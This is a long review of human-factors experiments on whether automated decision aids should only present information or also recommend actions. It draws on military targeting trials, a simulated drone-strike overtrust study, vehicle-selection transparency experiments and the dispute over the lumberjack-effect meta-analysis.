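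The Air Force held another trial in July 2026 with tools that "automate target action recommendations", according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* again describes runs with and without the companies' software, but gives no figures for speed or validity. In *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, Edwards (2026) adds that researchers collected data on the crews' workload, and that the head of the trial said a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources.

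### The comparison that the trials left out

None of the published DASH results compares recommendations with an aid that only presents information, which reflects the purpose of the series. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the first trial, told Henley, "We're not buying software to display more data." Crews without the new tools had their usual displays, which did not gather and filter the options. The new software introduced the filtering and the recommendations at the same time.

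Much of the benefit may have come from the filtering. One of the battle managers, Captain Steven Mohan, told DefenseScoop that finding all the pieces of a combined attack is a very slow process. Another, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, said he automatically thought of aircraft when he needed sensors on something, and that the trial had made him consider satellites, ships and cyber operations. An unranked list of everything that could reach the target in time would have saved the same search and shown him the same options.

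The Air Force could test this with little extra work, since the software already has the list. One set of crews would see the feasible weapons in alphabetical order, with their ranges, arrival times and risks, and another would see the same table in order of preference. The experimenters would hide the same faults in both, such as a weapon that cannot work in cloud. Until someone runs this test, DASH is evidence that software can help crews find valid options quickly, but not that the software has to recommend one.

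### A robot that disagreed at random

DASH measured the quality of the software's proposals. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used simulated drone strikes to measure how often people change a decision when a machine with no relevant information disagrees with them. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

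After participants had answered and rated their confidence, a robot gave its own opinion. It agreed with them on half of the 12 trials and disagreed on the rest, regardless of who was right. Participants could then change their answer before firing a missile or withdrawing. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decision was theirs, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

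| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answers. Since it disagreed on half of the trials, the 18-point drop in the laboratory was a loss of about 9 points over the whole session. The figures imply that people gave up about 72 percent of their wrong answers but only 53 percent of their correct ones, so they kept some sense of when they had been right. Those who kept their answers had been more confident in them from the start.

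The percentages for the online experiment are less consistent with each other. If people had changed right and wrong answers equally often, they would have been correct about 45 percent of the time after a disagreement. Holbrook and colleagues report that people changed wrong answers more often, which should have put the figure above 45 percent, but the reported figure is 41 percent. The high rate of changes is probably reliable, but the size of the drop in accuracy is less certain.

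The robot's appearance mattered little. People in the laboratory deferred as much to a projected robot as to a life-size one in the room. Online participants changed their identifications 68 percent of the time with a humanlike robot that talked and gestured, and 65 percent of the time with a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box. Belief in the robot's ability mattered more. Online participants rated the robot's ability at this task 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own 2.9, although they had never learned whether any of its answers were correct.

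Participants in the 2012 battlefield experiment resisted wrong advice much better, choosing correctly on about four trials in five. They could look at the map, whereas Holbrook's participants were unsure of their memory of a symbol that had disappeared by the time the robot gave its advice. It makes sense in that position to follow a machine one believes to be better, but they were mistaken to believe this without evidence. The rates of 58 and 67 percent are a poor guide to what drone crews would do, because the task was deliberately unlike real targeting procedures and the samples came from a university and the internet.

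The robot gave information by the definitions of Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, although Holbrook and colleagues describe its answers as recommendations about whether to kill. It told participants whether the picture had shown enemies or civilians and left the decision about the missile to them, much like the status cue in Crocoll and Coury's air-defence task. No group received an order to fire or withdraw, so the study cannot show whether advice would have been worse. It does show, like the icing experiment, that information can badly mislead people who have little means of checking it.

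To reduce this deference, Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Their own results are some evidence against the first idea, because participants had already committed to an answer, with as much time as they wanted, and most still changed it. StrikeView ran its solver only on request, and some users did ignore it, including a few who would have done better if they had used it.

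## Giving the operator the reasons as well as the advice

Some of StrikeView's users refused to use its solver because they did not know how the algorithm worked. Showing them the basis of its plans might have changed their minds, and it might also help operators notice when a plan is wrong. Researchers use the term "transparency" for display information that shows the basis of an aid's output. Transparency allows an aid to inform and advise at the same time, so a designer worried about wrong advice may not have to follow the 2007 recommendation to prefer information automation.

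### Surveillance routes and their context

Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014), in *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, tested an aid of this kind with 17 people, who had to reassign intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance assets, such as drones that watch an area, at short notice. Participants worked by hand, with decision automation, or with decision automation that also displayed contextual information. The researchers set the aid's reliability at 80 percent and varied how demanding the task was. They measured participants' surveillance coverage and the time they took to replan the routes.

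When the aid was correct, people achieved significantly better coverage than by hand. Performance fell when the aid was wrong, but Rovira and colleagues found that the contextual display made up for some of the loss.

They use "contextual information" to mean the state of factors that affect whether the recommendation is reliable. Suppose an aid plans a drone's route from a forecast of light winds, and the screen also shows that the forecast is nine hours old. The operator can't find a mistake in the route itself but has a reason to doubt it. Such a display could therefore help when the raw data are wrong, a fault the battlefield simulation did not include.

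The sample was small, and small experiments tend to detect an effect only when chance has exaggerated it, so the true benefit of the context may be smaller. The experiment also had no condition that gave the context without a recommendation. It shows that advice with context can do less harm than advice without it, but the context alone might have worked just as well.

### Two vehicles and a thunderstorm

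Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, added the missing condition by varying the information and the recommendation separately. They believed they were the first to do so. The 142 participants were students at the University of Western Australia, who had to choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. The vehicles could travel by air, land or water.

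Each vehicle had three scores, for time to destination, how easily others could discover it, and fuel consumption. Lower scores were better. The screen showed the importance of each score for that mission as a percentage. A map showed four environmental factors, such as traffic, each of which would raise or lower one of a vehicle's scores only if it lay on that vehicle's path.

An invented mission shows how the choice works:

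| | Importance | Aircraft | Ground vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 45% | 20 | 28 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 40 | 35 |
| Fuel consumption | 10% | 30 | 36 |

On these figures, the aircraft is better on time and fuel, which together account for 55 percent of the importance. But a thunderstorm on its path adds 12 to its time, bringing it to 32. The ground vehicle is now better on time and discoverability, which together account for 90 percent, so it is the right choice.

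Suppose the software overlooks the storm. The researchers had three groups with different amounts of extra information, and the fault would look different to each:

- The group with no extra information (46 people) had only the map, the scores and the percentages, and worked out the effect of the storm themselves.
- The medium group (48 people) also saw a bar chart of the software's final scores, on which the aircraft's time would be 20.
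- The high group (48 people) saw the same bars with the software's working, meaning a symbol for each factor it had counted and the number it had added or subtracted. There would be no storm symbol above the aircraft's bar.

Each participant did 60 missions without recommendations and 60 with them, and the researchers balanced the order. With recommendations on, the software outlined the recommended vehicle in yellow. In this example, that would be the aircraft. A participant who trusted the bars would choose the aircraft even without the outline.

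The experiment therefore comes close to the fair comparison that the search and battlefield studies lacked. The medium and high groups received information from the same kind of faulty calculation whether or not the software also gave them advice, and the raw data stayed on the map throughout. The recommendations were correct in 82.5 percent of missions. The researchers told participants that the system was highly reliable but not perfect, and gave them feedback after every mission.

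### Advice that was worth having

Although more than one in six recommendations was wrong, they raised accuracy from 85 to 89 percent across the three groups and cut the average time for a correct decision from 17.4 to 16.1 seconds. The next table separates the group without extra information from the other two. Figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from the group sizes and averages that Gegoff and colleagues report.

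| Extra information | Recommendation | Correct choices | Time for a correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | about 84% | about 14 s |
| None | Yes | about 86% | about 14 s |
| Medium or high | No | 86% | 18.9 s |
| Medium or high | Yes | 91% | 17.0 s |

Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 82.5 percent, slightly less than people scored unaided. The combination of person and software did better than either alone, as in the 2012 battlefield experiment.

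The extra information significantly improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it. By itself, it slowed people by more than four seconds and raised accuracy by about two points, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Gegoff and colleagues had predicted that the information would help people more when they had no recommendation.

This complicates the usual guidance to designers, which is to choose information automation when they can't guarantee reliable advice. Nobody could guarantee it in the vehicle task, but a designer who followed the guidance there would have given operators the version that scored 86 percent instead of the one that scored 91 percent.

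One possible reason is that a recommendation shows people which of their judgments to check. When the yellow outline conflicts with a participant's first impression, one of the two must be wrong, and the bars and symbols can help the participant work out which. A participant who has the bars but no recommendation gets no such warning. A calculation supports this, assuming that people's own mistakes were unrelated to the software's. To score 86 percent with recommendations alone, participants would have had to resolve about 60 percent of their disagreements with the software correctly, compared with about 75 percent to score 91 percent with both kinds of help.

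But the evidence that the information works only alongside advice is weaker than it sounds. The information raised accuracy by about five points with recommendations and by about two without them. Only the first gain was statistically significant, but that does not mean the gains differ. Gegoff and colleagues tested the difference directly, and it was not significant (*p* = .28). The safer conclusion is that they found no sign of the information helping more without recommendations.

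### What the average leaves out

Participants with extra information scored 91 percent overall. If they accepted 95 percent of the correct recommendations, they would have rejected only about 72 percent of the wrong ones. If they accepted 98 percent, they would have rejected only about 58 percent.

The experiment shows that imperfect advice helped on average, but it does not show whether a wrong recommendation does more harm than the wrong figures behind it. Testing that would require comparing missions with wrong recommendations to the equivalent missions in the other block, where the software made similar mistakes but gave no advice. Gegoff and colleagues analysed how people accepted and rejected advice only in the block with recommendations.

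### One more mistake in a hundred

The researchers did measure scrutiny in both blocks. After each choice, participants in the medium and high groups had three seconds to judge whether the software's information had been accurate. The recommendation could be right even when the information was wrong, because some errors didn't change which vehicle was better. If the software had added 10 for the storm instead of 12, the aircraft's time would have been 30, still worse than the ground vehicle's 28, so the software would still have recommended the ground vehicle. The researchers included such missions so that people could not just reject the advice whenever they spotted an error.

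Participants judged the information correctly on 94 percent of missions without recommendations and 93 percent with them. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = .04), and Gegoff and colleagues take it as a sign that people process information more deeply when they have to make the decision themselves.

The direction of the effect fits the idea that advice makes people check less, but the effect was tiny, at about one more mistake in a hundred missions, or less than one in a block of 60. People with recommendations were clearly still checking the information. It contained an error on about a third of missions, so someone who always answered "accurate" would have been right only about two-thirds of the time.

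Participants also had unusually strong reasons to check the information. They had to answer questions about it every time, learned whether their answers were correct and could earn a bonus for good performance. An operator who is never asked whether the figures are right may check much less, and a recommendation might then reduce scrutiny by more than one point.

### Showing the working

The high group saw more on the screen than the medium group but took less time to make correct decisions, 15.7 seconds against 19.9. They also reported a lower workload and trusted the system more. Gegoff and colleagues think the additional information was easy to take in because they presented it with simple symbols, whereas some earlier studies had explained recommendations with text or complicated graphics.

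The content of the display probably mattered too. In the thunderstorm example, a person in the medium group sees a bar of 20 without the steps behind it, and has to redo the sum to find out whether the software counted the storm. A person in the high group only has to notice that a symbol is missing.

Even good explanations took time to read, and the group with no extra information decided faster than the medium and high groups. The high group was faster than the medium group. The claim in the paper's summary that more information led to faster decisions is true only of that comparison.

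### Good advice accepted, bad advice still accepted

Earlier experiments with the same vehicle task show how explanations affect decisions when the advice is right and when it is wrong. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students used an aid that recommended the right vehicle on 75 percent of missions. Each student did 100 missions with low transparency, which showed only how the software weighed the three scores, and 100 with high transparency, which also showed its working. They had 25 seconds per mission.

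| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

These figures imply that overall accuracy rose from about 82.5 to 86.5 percent. Nearly all the gain came from people who stopped rejecting good advice. They still accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice, even though the display now contained the evidence against it.

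Signal detection theory separates these effects with two measures. Sensitivity (*d*′) is how well people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, and bias is how inclined they are to agree whether or not the recommendation is correct. High transparency increased both, and on the missions with wrong recommendations the two increases roughly cancelled out.

The pattern held across six of the laboratory's experiments with this task, which Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) combined in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. On average, high transparency made people faster, more likely to accept correct advice and better at telling good advice from bad, but it did not make them significantly more likely to reject wrong advice. Because the six experiments share a task, they are better evidence about this display than about explanations in general. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness,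 Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review by Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), describes work in which greater transparency improved both the acceptance of correct proposals and the rejection of incorrect ones.

The aid's reliability also matters. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested 193 people with aids that were 65 or 90 percent reliable and had medium or high transparency. With medium transparency, people accepted less of the correct advice from the less reliable aid. High transparency removed this difference, but people then rejected 76 percent of the less reliable aid's wrong recommendations and only 65 percent of the more reliable aid's.

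This resembles the 2007 battlefield experiment, where wrong advice did more harm when it came from the more reliable aid. The evidence for the 11-point difference is fairly weak, because the better aid gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations and the overall test for an interaction between reliability and transparency was not significant. Still, nothing in the results suggests that showing the reasoning protects people from the errors of an aid that is usually right.

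### When the aid admits doubt

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also tested whether it helps to show the software's level of confidence in its recommendations. For about half of their participants, each recommendation carried the label "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". Recommendations labelled "highly confident" were right 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those labelled "somewhat confident".

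The labels made no difference to overall accuracy, although people clearly used them:

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 87% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 74% | 64% |
| Overall accuracy implied by these figures | about 82% | about 88% |
| Accuracy of someone who always obeyed | 60% | 90% |

When the software's confidence was moderate, people did far better using their own judgment than they would have by always following its advice. When its confidence was high, they would have done slightly better by always following it. But they would then have accepted every high-confidence mistake, and those were the mistakes they were already worst at catching.

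The confidence label gives the software's estimate of its accuracy, whereas the context in Rovira and colleagues' surveillance task gives the operator facts with which to make that estimate. If the software does not detect a problem, such as an old forecast, its confidence will be unjustified, and the label will make matters worse. Tatasciore and colleagues give the same warning about software that misses or cannot access some information.

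### Reasons on request

Perhaps people pay too little attention to explanations because the display always shows them. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would make better use of explanations if they chose when to see them. They expected people to study the information more carefully when they had asked for it. Both experiments used an aid that was 80 percent reliable and compared high transparency, low transparency, and a free choice between the two.

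In the first experiment, 73 students looked at each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then chose how much explanation they wanted, all before the recommendation appeared. In the second, 88 students started with low transparency and could click for more at any time.

Participants asked for the full explanation on only 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second, even though the only drawback was the time it took to read. How often they asked varied widely from person to person. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never asked for it and 12 always did.

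Letting participants choose the level of transparency did not improve accuracy over either fixed display. Students in the first experiment accepted 91 percent of correct advice when they could choose, 92 percent with high transparency and 88 percent with low. Rejection of wrong advice did not differ significantly between the displays in either experiment. High transparency also did not significantly improve overall sensitivity in these two experiments, so there was less benefit for the choice to build on than in the earlier work.

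Students in the first experiment asked for explanations mostly on missions they had rated as harder. That is a sensible way to save effort, but a recommendation can also be wrong on a mission that looks easy. These students had to decide whether they wanted an explanation before they saw the advice, so they could not ask for the reasons behind a recommendation that surprised them. Students in the second experiment could ask after seeing the advice, but they did no better.

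The researchers marked some missions in the first experiment as high risk and deducted more from the bonus for mistakes on them, but students did not ask for significantly more explanation on those missions. Losing part of a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars is very different from facing risk in combat, so real operators may well behave differently. Even so, the result is a reason not to hide explanations behind a button and assume that people will press it when the stakes are high. Participants in the 2012 battlefield experiment also seldom used a button that showed the distances behind a recommendation.

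### A true reason for a wrong answer

An explanation can also fail by leaving out what the operator needs. In an online experiment, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, asked people to find the one hostile ship among six on a simplified radar screen. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship or shadowed it, so participants had to steer their own ship and watch which one responded. After five moves, software began to highlight the most likely suspect. Half of the 126 people in the analysis also saw a reason, such as that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves.

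The software was correct about 87 percent of the time, and people were correct on 75 percent of trials with its help. Giving them a reason for its advice did not improve their accuracy. When the software highlighted the wrong ship, people followed it 68 percent of the time without a reason and 74 percent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They reported more trust in the software when it gave reasons.

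Although the highlight only gave information, people followed wrong output far more often here than in the vehicle task, where they accepted just over a quarter of it. The evidence was past movements that were no longer on the screen. Patton and colleagues suggest that the effort of remembering them left people little capacity to use the explanation.

The type of reason probably contributed. Ships sometimes moved at random, so an innocent ship could behave like a hostile one for a while. The statement that it had shadowed the participant on 13 of 15 moves would then be true but would make the wrong answer more convincing. To see the mistake, a person would need the same count for the other five ships. The vehicle displays showed the alternative, with bars for both vehicles side by side, and a comparison with the map would show signs of most of the software's errors. The "Information" button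 in the 2012 battlefield task had the same weakness as the radar statement.

### From two vehicles to many weapons

The vehicle task resembles a weapon assignment in some important ways. The operator compares several options on several criteria, a correct calculation depends on conditions along the route, and the software can overlook one of those conditions. Time, fuel and the risk of discovery would all matter in choosing a missile or an aircraft. The Australian researchers also consulted Australian defence scientists about the displays.

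The largest difference is the number of options. With two vehicles, a person who realises the recommendation is wrong also knows the right answer. In the sensor-to-shooter simulation, 17 other pairings would remain, so an operator might correctly distrust the advice and still choose badly or run out of time. Explaining why one option is wrong would therefore be less useful there than in the vehicle task.

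However, more options do not always make wrong advice more harmful. In the 2012 battlefield experiment, people had only ten seconds to choose among 18 pairings, yet they chose correctly on about 81 percent of the trials with wrong advice. Students who had 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles were right on 72 or 73 percent of such trials. The battlefield rule mostly meant finding the shortest distance, which people could see on the map. How easily an operator can check the advice seems to matter at least as much as the number of alternatives.

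The recommendation saved little time in the vehicle task, and none for people who lacked the extra information. It would probably save more time if there were dozens of weapons to compare, which would strengthen the case for advice.

The time limits differ too. Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment allowed 60 seconds, so participants had time for the extra three to five seconds that the information added. An operator with ten seconds would not, and might have to choose between reading the reasons and studying the map.

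The screen in the vehicle task showed every fact that decided the right answer, including the importance of each criterion, so no student had to notice a factor that was missing from both the map and the software's working. A Tomahawk operator may have intelligence that the software lacks. An explanation would help in that case if it listed the factors the software used, because the operator could see what was missing.

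The participants were novices who did one task at a time and found out after every mission whether they had been right. A strike operator may never find out that another missile would have been better. Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies with experts, in settings such as nuclear power plants and ship navigation, have generally found that transparency improves performance. But those experts often supervised a system that acted by itself, instead of accepting or rejecting its proposals.

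It would also be hard to show the same explanation for a real weapon assignment. Two vehicles with three scores each need six bars, but the 300 or so solutions per problem that software generated in the Air Force's Las Vegas trials would need about 900. A designer would have to limit the explanation to the two or three options that the software ranks highest. If a fault had pushed the best weapon down to fifth place, the explanation would leave it out.

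## What the studies show when pooled, and the dispute over it

Most of the experiments that compared informing with advising were too small to be conclusive on their own, and their results conflicted. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments on automation, including the aircraft, icing, life-support and sensor-to-shooter studies. They wanted to test the hypothesis that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

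Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis was correct and found that the harm was greatest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, that is, from informing to advising. But the figure for that harm came from only two experiments, and both measured performance after the aid had stopped working, so it does not measure the effect of wrong advice.

### Turning results into ranks

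A meta-analysis normally averages the sizes of the effects in the original studies. Few of these studies had reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks instead:

1. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation. Working by hand always had rank 0, and a later stage or a higher level ranked above an earlier or lower one.
2. They ranked the same conditions by their results. Two conditions received different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. Otherwise they tied.
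3. They calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from +1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order.
4. They averaged tau across the experiments and tested whether the average differed from zero.

To calculate tau, one compares the conditions two at a time. A pair agrees if the condition with more automation also has the better result, and disagrees if it has the worse one. The published values fit the version of tau that allows for ties. With *C* agreements, *D* disagreements and *T* ties among *N* pairs, it is

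(*C* − *D*) / √(*N*(*N* − *T*)).

Take an invented experiment in which a recommendation leads to significantly better results than either working by hand or using an information aid, while the difference between those two is not significant:

| Condition | Rank by automation | Correct choices | Rank by result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0 | 70% | 1.5 |
| Information aid | 1 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Recommendation | 2 | 88% | 3 |

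Two of the three pairs agree and one is a tie, so tau is 2/√6, or about +.82. It would still be +.82 if the recommendation had raised accuracy to 99 percent. With fewer participants, the same percentages might not have differed significantly. All three conditions would then have tied, which Onnasch and colleagues scored as zero. A zero can therefore mean either that automation made no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. An experiment with six participants also counts as much as one with sixty.

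These were the main averages:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 |
| Return to manual | 9 | −.34 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

Across the pooled studies, more automation went with better routine performance and less work for the operator. It also went with poorer situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is going on) and poorer performance when the automation failed.

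The evidence is much stronger for the benefit than for the harm. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. That is defensible for a hypothesis stated in advance, but with the more common two-tailed test, only the routine result in this table would be statistically significant.

### The two experiments behind the largest figure

When Onnasch and colleagues looked at the six experiments whose conditions crossed from information analysis to action selection, the average for routine performance rose to +.68 and the average for return to manual fell to −.90, close to the lowest possible value. They called the move to action selection a critical boundary and advised designers who worry about breakdowns to keep people involved in selecting and carrying out actions.

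Besides the four experiments already named, the six include a study of scheduling several uninhabited aircraft by Cummings and Mitchell (2007) and a study of decision aids by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011). Their individual values show how little lies behind the −.90:

| Experiment | Routine performance | Return to manual | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury (aircraft) | +.71 | not measured | not scored |
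| Sarter and Schroeder (icing) | +1.00 | not measured | not scored |
| Rovira and colleagues (sensor-to-shooter) | +.84 | not measured | not scored |
| Cummings and Mitchell (uninhabited aircraft) | 0 | not measured | 0 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues (decision aids) | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Manzey and colleagues (life support) | +.91 | −.82 | −.71 |

Only the last two experiments have a value for return to manual, and they average −.91, essentially the published figure. The same three researchers ran both. The other seven experiments that measured return to manual average only −.17, which does not differ significantly from zero even on a one-tailed test.

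The life-support experiment does not support the boundary either. Only the students whose software had carried out the repairs did worse after it was gone. If the other two groups with an aid tie and this one ranks below them, tau is −2/√6, or −.82, which matches the published value. Performance therefore dropped between software that recommended an action and software that carried it out. At most one experiment, by Reichenbach and colleagues, shows that people who have received advice cope worse with a breakdown than people who have received only information.

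The routine figure is also weaker evidence for the value of advice than it seems. (The six values in the table average +.74, not the published +.68, for no obvious reason.) In the aircraft experiment, all three aids saved about the same amount of time, so three of the six pairs of conditions agree and three tie, which gives 3/√18, or +.71. That value reflects only the benefit of having an aid, not any added benefit from replacing a status cue with a recommendation. The +1.00 for the icing experiment would mean that the command display beat the status display when both were correct, but Sarter and Schroeder's summary mentions no such advantage. The sensor-to-shooter experiment is better evidence for advice, because its decision aids improved accuracy more than its information aid did.

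### Where the wrong advice went

Onnasch and colleagues counted following incorrect advice as a sign of poor situation awareness and combined it with other measures, such as questions about the state of the system. The −.90 for return to manual therefore does not include cases where operators followed incorrect advice.

Crossing the boundary from information automation to decision automation did not increase the loss of situation awareness. Three of the six experiments measured it, and their values average −.24, slightly weaker than the average of −.29 for all 11 experiments that did.

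The larger problem is that the analysis omits the main results on wrong advice. In the aircraft, icing and sensor-to-shooter experiments, wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information, at least under some conditions, but the analysis includes only these experiments' results with correct output. The published data contain one value each from the aircraft and icing studies, for routine performance. They contain three from the sensor-to-shooter study, and the published averages can be reproduced only if these are for routine performance, a secondary task and workload.

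Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later wrote in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that each study in the pooled analysis had to measure either situation awareness or performance after an unexpected failure. The published data for these three experiments would not have met that requirement. The pooled analysis therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that wrong advice does more harm than wrong information.

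### The case from experienced operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, have a different objection. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students:

| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance | Return to manual | Situation awareness |
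|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues (2009) | Military personnel new to the task | −.82 | not measured | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell (2007) | Active-duty military personnel | 0 | not measured | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | Airline pilots | +1.00 | not measured | not scored |

None of these experiments shows a loss of awareness or a problem with taking over from the automation. The average benefit to routine performance is also close to zero, at about +.05, compared with +.66 in the 12 experiments with students. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the lumberjack effect may hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but designers of complex systems have little reason to rely on it.

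The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. Calhoun and colleagues had six participants, and Cummings and Mitchell had three for each version of their aid. Experiments that small would usually produce ties whether or not automation made a difference.

Jamieson and Skraaning's stronger evidence comes from power-plant simulators. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describes two experiments on software that helps operators work through written procedures. In the first, in a French training simulator, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance when something failed, on situation awareness or on workload. But the reported test, *F*(2,10), suggests only six participants if each used all three versions. Jamieson and Skraaning also note that most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, that they worked alone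 instead of in crews, and that they did not have to use the software.

The second experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), avoided most of these weaknesses. It tested eight licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. The crews used four versions of the procedure software, from manual to highly automated. They began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, during which one valve stuck open. The software could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crew had to find the problem and close a second valve to block the leak. Later disturbances in the same scenario made the stuck valve matter again.

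The amount of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the fault. Situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack hypothesis predicts. The strongest form of the argument is therefore that researchers looked for the harm among professionals in realistic conditions and did not find it, and that situation awareness improved instead.

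### What failed in the reactor

Wickens and colleagues replied that the reactor experiment was not a proper test, mainly because the valve failed while the software worked correctly. They argued that a working aid for managing faults should help more when it does more, so there is no reason to expect it to cause harm.

This objection is largely right, although the event partly resembled a breakdown, because the software stopped and left the crew to act. It was certainly not a case of wrong advice, since the software never recommended a wrong action. Jamieson and Skraaning's own tables show how hard the event is to classify. In 2018, they listed the lack of an effect under routine performance. In 2020, they listed what appears to be the same result under performance during failure, and stated that the experiment had no measure of routine performance. Wickens and colleagues also object to the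 missing measure, because a trade-off has two sides and the experiment measured only one. That would not matter, though, if the experiment had reliably shown that there was no harm.

They also question the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, which they need to know to recover from a fault. The improvement in the ratings is evidence that automation helped operators see what mattered, but not that they followed the state of the plant more closely.

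However, the operators reported more difficulty staying involved with the task when the procedures were more automated, and the effect was fairly large. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight. But an operator may dislike an unfamiliar system and still perform well with it, so the ratings are better evidence of a risk worth investigating than of worse performance.

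The last objection is that eight crews are too few. When each crew uses both versions of the software, eight crews give an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference between the versions only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. A smaller but serious loss could easily go unnoticed.

Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios, and the effects on response time and task performance were again far from significant (*p* = .78 and *p* = .70). These results make a large loss unlikely in that task, but they do not address the objection that the software had given no wrong advice.

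Wickens and colleagues concede that the 2014 analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they regard the issue as open. They add that aviation accident reports often cite a loss of situation awareness as a possible cause. These reports show that professionals can lose track of what automation is doing, but they leave out flights on which nothing went wrong, so they cannot establish whether this happens more often with one kind of aid than another.

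Wrong commands harmed the performance of Sarter and Schroeder's pilots more than wrong status displays did. This is the most relevant result from professionals, and both sides overlook it. Jamieson and Skraaning's table includes only the study's +1.00 for routine performance, because the 2014 analysis had taken only that figure from the study. They raise a serious challenge to claims about breakdowns, but the best evidence on professionals who receive wrong advice supports the other side.

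### Whether automation comes in degrees

The dispute also concerns the ranking itself. In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning responded to an article by David Kaber, who has run several experiments on levels of automation. By their account, he accepts that the experiments have produced inconsistent results but considers the levels "handy" for designers. He would refine them and keep them at least until researchers have something better.

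Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a scale is of little use if it does not predict how people will perform. They also doubt that complex systems have a single degree of automation. When they reanalysed a 1998 simulator study, they tried to rank six reactor scenarios by how often, and for how long, automatic devices had been active, but they could justify almost any order depending on the formula. They cite a US aviation report on airlines that wrote explicit levels of automation into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that do not fit a ranked order.

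The objection is weaker for the weapon-assignment experiments, because an unsorted list of pairings, a sorted list and a single best choice have a clear order, at least when they contain the same data. But the two numbering schemes for the Tomahawk display show that researchers can disagree even about a simple aid. A single ranking can also hide which step causes the harm, as it did with the life-support results, and Kaber's finer distinctions would help identify that step.

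### Submarines and aircraft

Some later experiments have tested information and decision automation separately. In a simulated submarine control room, Tatasciore and colleagues asked students to keep track of nearby vessels. In the first study, published online in 2019, one aid gathered and analysed information and another recommended decisions. Late in the task, the aid either shut down or began to give incorrect advice. The recommendations improved performance and reduced workload more than the information did. Students were able to take over after either aid shut down and also coped when the recommendations were wrong, so the experiment found no additional harm from moving from information to advice.

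The follow-up, *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out. Participants classified each vessel, marked the point where it would come closest to the submarine, and dived when necessary. Late in the task, the recommending aid suggested a wrong classification, while the other aid made the wrong classification itself.

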